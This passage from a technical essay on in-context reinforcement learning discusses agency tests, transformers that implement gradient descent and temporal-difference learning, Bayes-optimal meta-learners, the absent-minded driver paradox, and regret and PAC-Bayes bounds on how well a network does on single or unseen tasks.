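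A pocket calculator is similar. Its engineers fixed the answer to every multiplication it can perform, but they did not work out those answers. The calculator does the multiplying, and anyone who wants to predict its display needs to know that. The two-tier reading likewise claims that the network responds to a history by selecting a policy, and that we predict the network best by describing it this way. Unlike the existence of a single function λ_w, this is an empirical claim and could be false.

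If each history does pose a new problem, we can also ask how well the network solves it. Bowling and Elelimy measure this by considering a deviation φ, a systematic change to the policies that the learning rule selects, such as replacing all of them with one fixed policy. The regret for not deviating is

$$R(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\mid \phi(\sigma),h_t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\mid \sigma,h_t\big]\Big)$$

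where G_t is the discounted reward over a long stretch from time t, and h_t is the history that the agent actually produced. For the exploring player on a dead machine, take the deviation "always left" and let G_t be the coins still to come. Before the first pull, the deviation would earn half a coin more on average. At the other nine pulls it makes no difference, so the average regret is 0.05. An agent counts as hindsight rational if its regret approaches zero for every deviation in some chosen set. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that this can't rank two agents in order of quality, because each one produces different histories and so meets different problems. It only measures how well an agent has adapted to the situations it got itself into.

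### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers an experimental test for agency. It defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If the experimenters changed the ice so that the mouse usually slipped, the mouse would do better to go left. To find out whether it adapts, they have to keep the ice that way for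 many episodes, so that the mouse can learn about it, and then observe its settled behaviour. Changing the ice for a single episode would not be enough, because the mouse would have no opportunity to respond.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to two borderline cases, a thermostat and reinforcement learning. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent, but the thermostat alone does not. Similarly, in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the trained policy "in general" is not, because it is frozen and would need retraining to adapt.

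An in-context learner is an exception to that generalisation because its behaviour can change while its weights stay frozen. In Duan and colleagues' random tasks, the same action has different consequences in each new task, yet the network performed nearly as well as the best hand-designed algorithms. An ordinary policy that ignores earlier episodes could not have done that without retraining.

Passing the test is a matter of degree, however. The exploring player adapts when the right arm is dead, but if that arm were dead only for the first pull, the player would leave after one pull and never find out that the arm had become live. Kenton and colleagues also require the adaptation to have a purpose, meaning that it should disappear when the action no longer affects the outcome. The exploring player fails this stricter test. If coins dropped or failed to drop regardless of which arm it pulled,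 it would still move to the left arm when no coin appeared, though the move would achieve nothing. Its program responds to missing coins, which happens to be a good way to choose an arm on the machines it was designed for.

Kenton and colleagues' method can't refute the deflationary reading, because it looks for changes in a decision rule, and what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. If we model each episode separately and let the network's memory determine the rule it follows in that episode, the rule changes as the context grows. If we treat the network's entire life as one long decision problem, its rule is λ_w, which changes only with retraining. Kenton and colleagues accept that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. The method is still informative once we have chosen to model episodes separately, because only some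 frozen networks adapt from one episode to the next.

It also improves on judging by predictions alone. In 2018, Orseau and two co-authors proposed that a system is an agent if a description in terms of some objective greatly compresses its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. The rock behaves just as an optimal pipe-blocker would, and we could distinguish the two only by changing the pipe.

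Measuring how much the context affects behaviour also doesn't show whether the effect is useful. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one network to send messages to a second network, which acts. They measured a message's influence by how much the second network's action probabilities changed when a blank replaced the message. A message that disrupted the policy could score as high as one that improved it, so when they trained the sender, they multiplied this influence by an estimate of how useful the change was.

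### What the forward pass computes

These tests examine only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers have also studied the forward pass, the computation through the layers that turns a context into an output. If the forward pass carries out a recognisable learning algorithm, the inner tier is more than an observer's summary of the behaviour. A proof by construction can show that certain weights would make a network run such an algorithm, but researchers need training experiments to find out whether networks acquire those weights.

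von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, did both for linear regression. The context contains N pairs of inputs and outputs that follow an unknown rule y = Wx, and the network must predict y for a new x. Gradient descent, the standard way to learn such a rule, starts from a guess for W and moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. After one step of size η from W = 0, the prediction for the new input is

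$$\hat{y}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

This is a sum of the outputs in the context, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3. With η = 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". An attention layer in a transformer also computes a sum weighted by matches. Linear attention is a simplified version that leaves out a normalising step called the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of linear attention can reproduce the gradient step exactly, without ever storing or changing W.

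They then trained such layers on randomly generated regression tasks, with ten examples in each context and no task repeated. A trained single layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions. After a correction for equivalent ways of writing the weights, its weights matched the construction. Training also set the step size η to a value that worked well on average over the tasks, so the outer tier tuned the inner algorithm. Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they had also learned to adjust for the shape of the error surface. Von Oswald and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation, meaning that a trained network itself runs an optimiser. They expect their findings to explain only a limited part of what larger transformers do. A parallel study by Akyürek and co-authors gave a more complicated construction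 and found that trained transformers performed as well as gradient descent, but according to von Oswald and colleagues it was unclear whether training found the constructed weights.

Regression involves no rewards. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, moved closer to the problem of choosing a policy. They gave a transformer the record of some fixed policy in a new task and asked it to estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the policy would collect from there. Temporal-difference learning is a classic method for this. It describes each state s by a list of features φ(s), estimates the state's value as v·φ(s), and after each move from s to s′ with reward r makes the update

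$$v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma\,v\cdot\varphi(s')-v\cdot\varphi(s)\big]\,\varphi(s)$$

The estimate for s moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The step size is α, and γ is the discount.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, each layer of a linear-attention transformer carries out one round of these updates on the whole context. They demonstrated this with a 15-layer network whose weights they constructed, and its error over 300 random tasks fell as the context grew. They also constructed weights for several other evaluation methods, including residual gradient. Then they trained transformers on many random tasks, rewarding only accurate estimates, and the weights consistently converged to the form that implements temporal-difference learning. The outer training algorithm was itself a version of temporal-difference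 learning, so the network might have inherited the method from it. They partly explain the convergence by proving that, for a single layer, the weights that implement the method lie in a set that training does not leave once it enters. They did not prove that training must reach this set.

A designer has to compare policies as well as evaluate them. These experiments cover only evaluation, since the policy in the context was fixed and the network chose no actions.

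In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of zeros and ones in which each entry depends on the one before. The network is given several sequences with the same hidden transition probabilities and must complete another. They prove that, for a certain family of weights, the layers of a linear-attention transformer carry out preconditioned gradient descent (the step size varies with the direction) on several objectives at once, reducing a squared error while increasing a number of linear quantities. The theorem concerns weights they selected, so it does not show that a trained network optimises those objectives.

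For a single layer, they can also write down the best solution in an enlarged space of parameters, but they prove that recovering transformer weights that achieve it is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. So even when theory describes the ideal inner learner exactly, the outer tier may have no practical way to install it.

Trained networks do not all learn in context by the same algorithm. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different random processes, each with ten states. To find which internal connections mattered, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. When K was small, the trained network identified which process had produced the sequence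 and retrieved that process's transition probabilities from its weights. When K was large, it counted which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the context. For intermediate K, the network first learned to count and later switched to retrieval during training, much like the loss of in-context learning that Singh and colleagues observed.

The deflationary reading fits the retrieving network, because training stored K answers and the context only selects one of them. This network can predict well from shorter sequences than the counting network needs, but it fails on a process that was not among the K. The counting network has no stored answer for a new process and has to construct one from the context, so an account that mentions only the contents of its weights leaves out most of how it reaches a prediction. Both networks adapt to their context with fixed weights,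 and an observer who tested them only on the training processes might not notice the difference. According to Gibson and colleagues, retrieval ends once there are more training processes than the network can reliably encode and retrieve. A more varied set of training tasks can therefore change which reading fits.

These networks only predicted, however, and their outputs had no effect on the sequences they read, so we can't apply Kenton and colleagues' test to them directly. They are evidence that a forward pass can run a learning algorithm, which is a weaker claim than that it compares policies by their consequences. We would need a third kind of evidence to show that a network's memory tracks the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian learner.

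### A program that writes its successor

In one theoretical model, an agent literally selects its next policy. Orseau and Ring defined this self-modifying agent, which runs on its own hardware, before they developed a model in which the environment computes the agent. At each step, the current program π_t reads the latest observation and outputs an action a_t and the program π_{t+1} that will run at the next step. If it exceeds a fixed number of computing steps or a fixed amount of memory, default values replace its output. The new program may be an exact copy of the old one, or a copy with the latest observation written into it.

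If h is the history of actions and observations so far, the value of a program is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h\,a_t\,o_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},\,h\,a_t\,o_t)\big]$$

Here ρ gives the probability of each observation, while u and γ_t are the utility and the time weight, as in the embedded model. The last term is the value of the successor, so a program that takes an excellent action but then writes a poor successor has a low value. Orseau and Ring write that the best initial program does well partly by "choosing good future policies for itself".

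The exploring player can be built from two programs, P and L, starting with P. If the last pull of the right arm paid nothing, P outputs "left" and L, which always pulls left and copies itself. Otherwise P outputs "right" and a copy of itself. We can say that this player selects a policy, not just that it behaves "as if" it did, because the selected policy is in its output. But P outputs L without designing it, since P's designer wrote the full text of L into P, and P doesn't compare L with any alternative.

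Even with self-modification, the only maximisation is over the initial program π₁, as in the embedded model. The deflationary reading therefore applies as fully as it does to a network with fixed weights.

A recurrent network is a restricted case of the same model. Its program at any moment consists of its weights and its hidden state. At each step it outputs an action and a new hidden state, and it copies the weights unchanged. Like the network, the self-modifying agent reads only the latest observation, so it can remember anything older only by writing it into its successor. An in-context learner can change only what it remembers, and its trained weights still determine how it uses those memories. A self-modifying agent can also replace its learning procedure, including the part that determines how it will modify itself later.

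## What an optimal outer design implies about the inner learner

Suppose the outer tier has succeeded completely, so that no other program would score better on average over the task distribution. The training score measures only that average and sets no separate requirement for any particular history. But if the network can represent every policy, then after any history its own behaviour can produce, it has to predict or act as an ideal Bayesian learner would with the task distribution as its prior.

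### The best predictor

The proof is simplest for a network that only predicts. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the training as follows. The training process draws a task θ with probability P(θ), and the task generates a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The network reads the sequence one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol. If π(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that actually came, its log loss is −log π(x). The average loss over tasks and sequences is

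$$\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\sum_{x}P(x\mid\theta)\,\big[-\log\pi(x)\big]=-\sum_{x}P(x)\log\pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

The task drops out on the right because the loss depends only on the sequence. What remains is P(x), the mixture, which averages the tasks' own probabilities according to how often training draws each task. If we subtract the loss that the mixture itself would have, we get the network's expected excess loss:

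$$\varepsilon=\sum_{x}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only if π equals P. The mixture is therefore the unique best predictor.

A mixture may sound like a fixed average, but it adapts. Suppose half of the coins in training always land heads and half always land tails. The mixture gives probability 1/2 to a sequence of all heads and 1/2 to a sequence of all tails. It therefore predicts heads with probability 1/2 on the first toss, and after that toss it is certain of the rest. In general, we get the prediction for the next symbol by dividing the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the shorter one:

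$$\frac{P(x_{1:t})}{P(x_{<t})}=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

The right-hand side averages the predictions for each task, weighted by the posterior, which is the probability of each task given the symbols so far. This is the Bayesian prediction. On any single training task θ, its total loss exceeds that of a predictor given the task by at most −log P(θ).

Suppose each training task is a coin whose chance of heads is anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. After n heads in t tosses, the Bayesian prediction for heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2), so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 0.67. If the engineers instead draw the coins from a Beta(10,10) distribution, most coins are close to fair. This prior has the same effect as adding ten heads and ten tails to the record, whereas the uniform prior adds one of each. The prediction is then 17/30, or about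 0.57. Two networks with the same architecture would give different predictions after the same ten tosses because their engineers chose different training tasks.

The network can do this without being given Bayes' rule. Among all the training sequences that begin with seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss is heads two thirds of the time, because coins that favour heads produce such beginnings more often. A network that matches this frequency makes the Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule. They say that training "amortises" the Bayesian calculation, or does it in advance.

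The network needs a memory, but it does not have to remember everything. For the coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, since heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same prediction. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. We can draw the ideal predictor as a lattice with one state for each pair of counts, where each toss moves the predictor to a neighboring state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 20 memory cells, on sequences of ten tosses. When they projected its memory onto two dimensions, the states formed a lattice that closely resembled the ideal one.

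### The best policy

For a network that acts, we can prove a similar result by changing its behaviour after one history only. Let π be a policy that is best on average among all policies that can depend on the whole history. Let h be a history that π produces with probability P^π(h) greater than zero, and let π^h be its continuation policy from there. We can split its average value into two parts:

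$$V(\pi)=A+P^{\pi}(h)\,\big[R(h)+V_h(\pi^h)\big],\qquad V_h(\pi')=\sum_{M}P(M\mid h)\,V_{M,h}(\pi')$$

A is the contribution of all runs that never pass through h, and R(h) is the reward already received in h. V_{M,h}(π′) is the reward a continuation π′ would earn after h if the task were M, so V_h averages this over the posterior on tasks.

Suppose some other continuation π′ had a higher value V_h. Consider a new policy that follows π′ after h and π everywhere else. This change does not affect A, R(h) or the probability of reaching h, because these quantities depend only on what happens before h or on other branches. The average value would therefore rise by P^π(h) times the difference between the values of the two continuations. But π is the best policy, so no better continuation can exist.

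The posterior in this argument uses only what the environment returned. As Ortega and colleagues explain, the network's own past actions are not evidence about the task, because the network produced them without access to the task's identity.

This result has another form in game theory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe it as well known that if a decision maker has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has seen and done, its plan is optimal if and only if no revision would improve the plan at any point it reaches. They call a plan that meets this condition time consistent.

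The result also supplies the criterion C required for a two-tier reading. For an optimal network, C is the remaining reward averaged over the posterior, and it covers every history the network could reach. The result does not show how the network finds its responses, because a network that computed posteriors and one that had stored every answer would both satisfy the theorem.

The restriction to histories that can occur matters more for action than for prediction. The exploring player at the slot machine always pulls the right arm first. Suppose we changed its program so that, after pulling left first, it would pull a dead right arm forever. Its average would still be 6.7 coins, because it never pulls left first. The average score does not constrain what the player does after such a history, though a fault or an outside intervention could produce one. In the training procedure that Ortega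 and colleagues outline, the network begins with nearly random actions and gradually commits to those with the highest estimated value, so it is trained on some situations that its final policy avoids.

The first result covers networks that learn to predict an expert's actions, such as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, and the second covers networks trained on reward. Both concern averages. Ortega and colleagues note that changing the probabilities of tasks according to the network's performance can produce risk-sensitive policies instead.

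### When the average is nearly perfect

No real training run reaches the exact optimum, so we need to know how much a small average error allows at a particular history. Let d(h) be the expected excess log loss of the network's next prediction after history h. Because the log of a product is a sum, the total excess loss splits into contributions from every history at which the network makes a prediction:

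$$\varepsilon=\sum_{h}P(h)\,d(h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d(h)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{P(h)}$$

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. The bound is useful for common histories and worthless for rare ones. Suppose training uses coins with uniformly distributed biases and sequences of 21 tosses, and the network comes within 0.001 nats of the ideal total loss. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.)

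| History | Probability | Largest possible excess at the next toss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails, heads, heads | 1/20 | 0.02 |
| 20 tosses with 10 heads, in one given order | about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3,900 |
| 20 tosses with 10 heads, averaged over all orders | 1/21 | 0.021 |

After heads, tails, heads, heads, the correct prediction is 4/6, and the bound keeps the network's prediction between roughly 0.57 and 0.75. After one particular sequence of 20 tosses with ten heads, the correct prediction is 1/2, but the bound of 3,900 nats allows practically any prediction, since an excess of five nats would already mean that the network was almost certain of one outcome when both were equally likely.

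The bound in the last row of the table is much tighter because the 184,756 possible orders have a combined probability of 1/21. The average excess across them can't exceed 0.021 nats, although the network's predictions could still be terrible for a few of them. If the network remembers only the counts, it gives the same prediction for all of these orders, so the 0.021 bound holds for each one. What we can infer about a single history depends partly on which histories the network treats as equivalent, and we can't learn that from its average score.

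At any given length, the excess averaged over the histories the network meets is at most 0.001 nats, so the chance of reaching a history where the excess is above 0.1 nats is at most one per cent. This assumes that histories arise in their usual proportions, which need not hold if someone can choose the tosses, since they can always choose the one order that the network handles badly.

The swapping argument gives a matching bound for rewards. If a policy's average reward is within δ of the best possible, then its average reward after history h is within δ/P^π(h) of the best continuation. For example, a slot-machine player always pulls right first and averages 0.01 coins less than the optimum. If the first pull pays with probability 0.4, then after that success the player averages at most 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 coins less than the best continuation.

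### Comparing trained networks with ideal ones

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. They chose 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate a Bayesian solution:

- In the ten prediction tasks, the network had to predict coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from a bell curve or an exponential distribution. These tasks differed in their priors, and some priors were lopsided.
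- In the four decision tasks, it played two-armed bandits whose rewards were either all-or-nothing or drawn from a bell curve.

Every task lasted 20 steps. The networks were recurrent, with a memory of 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandit tasks. The researchers trained ten networks for each kind of task, each from different random starting weights.

Their first test compared behaviour. For prediction, they gave the network and the Bayesian solution the same observations and added up the divergence between the two sets of predictions over 20 steps. For the bandits, they compared rewards, since different policies can be equally good. They found the trained networks virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian solutions. The networks still matched them closely in examples that ran for 30 steps, although training episodes had lasted only 20. The benchmark for the bandits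 was a policy based on the Gittins index, which is presumably close to optimal, but not exactly optimal, in a game of 20 pulls.

The second test followed the networks during training. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early on, but later they all converged on the Bayesian behaviour. They learned to handle some steps of an episode earlier in training than others. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian solution is a fixed point of training, meaning that training settles there once it reaches it. They observed this in networks that did reach it, on tasks simple enough to have a known solution.

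The third test compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayesian solution. In computer science, one machine simulates another if we can translate every state of the second into a state of the first that produces the same outputs and leads to the correct next state. Mikulik and colleagues adapted this idea to machines with continuous states, which can only match approximately. They reduced the recurrent network's memory to between two and four dimensions, as many as the Bayesian solution needs. These dimensions accounted for at least 88 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' memories. They then trained a separate small network to translate between this reduced memory and the Bayesian solution's statistics, and checked both the translated states and the outputs on 500 new episodes.

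Mikulik and colleagues could recover the Bayesian statistics fairly accurately from the network's memory, and the outputs computed from those statistics were close to the network's own. Translating from the Bayesian solution to the network often worked less well. They think this is because the networks keep unnecessary detail. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same Bayesian state but may lead to two different network states, and no translation can recover that difference from the Bayesian state. Nothing in training rewards a network for merging such states. The extra detail matters for the bound on individual histories, because a network that stores the two orders differently could also respond to them differently.

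The state comparison alone can't show that a network has learned to track beliefs. In the bandit tasks, even networks with random, untrained weights often scored about as well on it as trained ones. The suggested explanation is a "reservoir effect". A large random network tends to map every input history to a different memory state, so a flexible translator can work out the Bayesian statistics from that state, even though the untrained network makes no sensible use of them. Mikulik and colleagues therefore require both the states and the outputs to match.

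The reverse translation is a more direct check. The researchers placed a translated Bayesian state into the network's memory and computed the network's output from it. If the output is right, the network must be using those statistics. But the match was weaker in this direction, and the cause is uncertain because they also had to set all the other dimensions of the memory to their average values.

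Even a perfect match in both directions would not show how the network chooses an action. A table listing the best action for every pair of counts would pass the test, and so would a network that compared the alternatives. The test also covers only the histories that the researchers sampled. In the bandit tasks, a trained network generated these histories, so they included few situations that a good player avoids.

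Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) studied a harder class of problems in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. Each sequence consisted of 256 zeros and ones from a source whose bias changed abruptly at hidden moments. An ideal predictor has to consider every way of cutting the past into segments, as well as every bias within each segment. The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the past, but efficient exact algorithms exist for a few assumptions about when changes occur. One such assumption is that the bias changes at the midpoint with probability 1/2, then at the midpoint of each half with probability 1/2, and so on.

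Genewein and colleagues trained several recurrent networks and a transformer, each from ten random starting points, and measured their excess loss on 10,000 new sequences from the training distribution. Under the midpoint rule, the best run of every architecture came close to the exact algorithm, except for the simplest recurrent network, which did slightly worse. Typical runs were less consistent under this rule, so some architectures were easier to train than others. Under another rule for the changes, every run of every network matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. Accuracy declined on much longer sequences. The study measured only predictions, so it extends Mikulik and colleagues' finding about behaviour to harder problems, but not their finding about internal states.

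### When one response can't change alone

The swapping proof replaces the continuation after one history and leaves the response to every other history unchanged. A real network may have no weights that do this, in which case even perfect training produces a network whose responses are not the best ones under the posterior. Duan and colleagues' largest bandit problem was a different case, because good weights existed but reward training did not find them.

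A network can have the best possible weights for its design and still make wrong predictions. Suppose half of the coins have two heads and half are fair. If the first toss is tails, the coin must be fair, and the probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2. If the first toss is heads, the coin probably has two heads, and the probability of heads on the second toss is 5/6. Now take a network with a single weight w, which predicts heads with probability 1/2 + w after heads and 1/2 − w after tails. It therefore assigns probability 1/2 + w to the second toss matching the first. The tosses match 3/4 of the time, so the best value of w is 1/4. With this weight, the network predicts heads with probability 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails, and both predictions are wrong. Correcting the first requires w = 1/3, which makes the second even worse. The network has full information about the first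 toss, but it can't make both predictions correct because one weight controls them both.

Real networks have far more weights, but they also have far more histories to cover. Ortega and colleagues point out that if no two histories are equivalent, the number of separate responses a network has to learn grows exponentially with the episode's length. The network must rely on some general rule for most of these histories, and improving its response to one can affect its responses to many others.

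Limited memory causes a similar problem. Suppose a network has learned from the uniformly distributed coins but sees only the last toss. After nine heads and then a tail, a predictor with the full record gives heads a probability of 10/12. The network must give the same probability after every history that ends in tails, and the best choice is 1/3. This is the Bayesian prediction given only the last toss, but not given the whole history.

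Genewein and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A predictor that ignores earlier symbols can't match the mixture in general, however large or flexible it is, because the posterior depends on the history. They say the same argument applies to any fixed finite window, although longer windows should allow better approximations. Mikulik and colleagues tested networks that could read only a fixed number of recent steps. Very short windows greatly reduced performance. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance, but in others performance levelled off below that of the recurrent network.

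When a network acts, its actions also partly determine which histories it will later be unable to tell apart. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, an absent-minded driver leaves a bar and has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he needs a single rule for both.

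If he plans to continue every time, he gets 1, and if he plans to exit every time, he gets 0. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

$$p^2\cdot 1+p(1-p)\cdot 4$$

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an intersection and reconsiders. With this plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of all his visits are to the first. Suppose he uses these odds to choose a new rule for the rest of the journey:

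$$\tfrac35\big[p^2+4p(1-p)\big]+\tfrac25\big[p+4(1-p)\big]$$

This expression equals 1.6 at p = 2/3, but its maximum is 1.8, at p = 1/3. So he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

The swapping proof does not apply here because it relies on a change after h not affecting the probability of reaching h. The driver's rule covers both intersections, so changing it for the first also changes how often he reaches the second. The odds of three to two no longer hold under the new rule. If he continued with probability 1/3 on every trip, three quarters of his visits would be to the first intersection, and his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

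Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning in the bar and acting on the road involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. They argue that at an intersection the driver can determine only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he exits now, his expected payoff is 2/5 × 4, or 1.6. If he continues, it is 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. He has no reason to prefer either action, so he can keep to his plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) they say that, in general, the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

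Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this approach in their original paper and proved that every optimal plan passes such a test. They also showed that a plan can pass without being optimal. In another of their examples, a decision maker forgets his first move, and a poor plan passes the test because changing either of its two moves alone brings no improvement. So a network could respond as well as possible at every point, given the rest of its behaviour, and still be worse than another program the designer could have installed.

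*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a response to critics, accepts that Aumann and colleagues' assumption is plausible but denies that it is the only reasonable one. It asks why a driver who changes his mind at one intersection should expect not to do so at the next, when the circumstances are identical. If he expects any change to carry over, the only rule he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That rule earns about 1.19 on average, less than the 4/3 of the original plan.

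The payoffs matter more to a designer than this disagreement about how the driver should reason. The designer chooses one rule for every visit, and the best rule is to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves write that commitment to the best advance plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". A program that recalculated its policy at every intersection, on the assumption that it would follow the result at both, could do worse than one that carried out the plan.

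We apply the example to short context windows ourselves, though the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *absentminded driver* mentions limited storage space as a possible cause of the driver's problem. Suppose a network steers a car and its context holds only the current camera image. It receives the same input at both intersections, so its fixed weights produce the same probabilities. If training on average reward succeeds, the network will continue with probability 2/3, the best possible program for that window. This does not imply that its action is the best continuation under its beliefs about where it is, since that depends on whether we change one action or the whole rule. If we lengthen the window enough to include the previous intersection, the two histories become distinct and the swapping proof applies again. The best network then continues at the first intersection, exits at the second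 and earns 4 on every trip.

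## From the average over training tasks to a single task or a new one

Even the best possible network is best only on average over the task distribution p. A user has one task, or a series of tasks that may differ from those in training. Suppose the engineers have an outer guarantee, meaning they have proved or measured that the network's regret averages ε over p. We can work out how much this implies for one task, for a different mix of tasks, and for tasks that never came up in training.

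### One task, or a different mix

Let R(M) be the network's expected regret on task M. It can't be negative, because no policy earns more on M than the best policy for M. If more than 1/k of the tasks had regret above kε, those tasks alone would raise the average above ε. So at most 1/k of the tasks can have regret above kε, which is Markov's inequality. For a particular task, the same reasoning gives R(M) ≤ ε/p(M).

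The exploring player at the slot machine shows that this bound can be exact. Its average regret is 0.3 coins. The right arm is dead on 60 per cent of machines, so the regret on a dead machine is at most 0.3/0.6, or 0.5 coins, which is exactly what the player loses there. The player who always pulls left has an average regret of 2.0 coins, and its regret on a live machine is exactly 2.0/0.4, or 5 coins. We can't tighten the bound without knowing more about the learner than its average regret.

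Markov's inequality applies to regret, but not to a network's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal learner, because that shortfall can be negative on some tasks. For example, the player who always pulls left earns 5 coins on a dead machine, while the Bayes-optimal player earns 4.5. Gains like this can keep the average shortfall small despite larger losses on other tasks.

Now suppose the network meets tasks with probabilities q instead of p, and no task is more than C times as common as it was in training. Then

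$$\sum_M q(M)\,R(M)=\sum_M \frac{q(M)}{p(M)}\,p(M)\,R(M)\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon$$

If the exploring player moves to a casino where 90 per cent of machines have a dead right arm, dead machines are 1.5 times as common as before. The bound is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 coins, which is again exactly what the player loses on average. The same calculation works for any quantity that can't be negative, including the safety costs that some tasks limit with a budget.

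C can become very large when tasks have many features. If ten features vary independently and each is twice as common as in training, a task with all ten is 2^10, or 1,024, times as common.

If p gives a task zero probability, the average regret in training puts no bound on the regret for that task. Suppose a machine's right arm pays nothing on its first pull and one coin on every later pull. A player who knew this could earn nine coins by pulling right throughout. The exploring player pulls right once, gets nothing, and then earns an average of 4.5 coins from the left arm. Its regret is 4.5 coins, 15 times its average in training, and no training result could have revealed this because training never included such a machine. If a share s of the new tasks lies outside the support of p and the regret on any task is at most B, the average regret is at most Cε + sB, but this bound is useful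 only if someone can estimate s.

### Practised tasks and unseen tasks

Engineers usually know how well the network does on the N tasks it practised, which it may have memorised, but not its average over p. Laskin and colleagues found that in Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not learn in context on others. The density-ratio bound can't help here, because if tasks vary continuously, like the hidden platform's position in Watermaze, a new task almost certainly differs from all N practised ones, which makes C infinite relative to the practised set.

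The simplest solution is to test the network on new tasks from p. Suppose the engineers run the ten-pull game on 1,000 new machines and count how many of the ten possible coins the network misses. With 95 per cent confidence, the true average is at most about 0.4 coins above the measured one.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, instead use the results on the training tasks themselves. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the engineers choose a probability distribution P over weights, such as a cloud around the initial weights. After training they have another distribution Q, such as a cloud around the trained weights. Let the loss on each task lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training tasks,

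$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here L̂ is the average loss on the practised tasks, L is the average loss over all tasks from p, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. Memorising many separate tasks requires weights that are very improbable under P, which makes the KL term large. The table shows the penalty (the square root in the formula) for δ = 0.05.

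| Training tasks | Divergence, in nats | Penalty | Penalty in the ten-coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.17 | 1.7 coins |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.017 | 0.17 coins |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | above 1 | no information |
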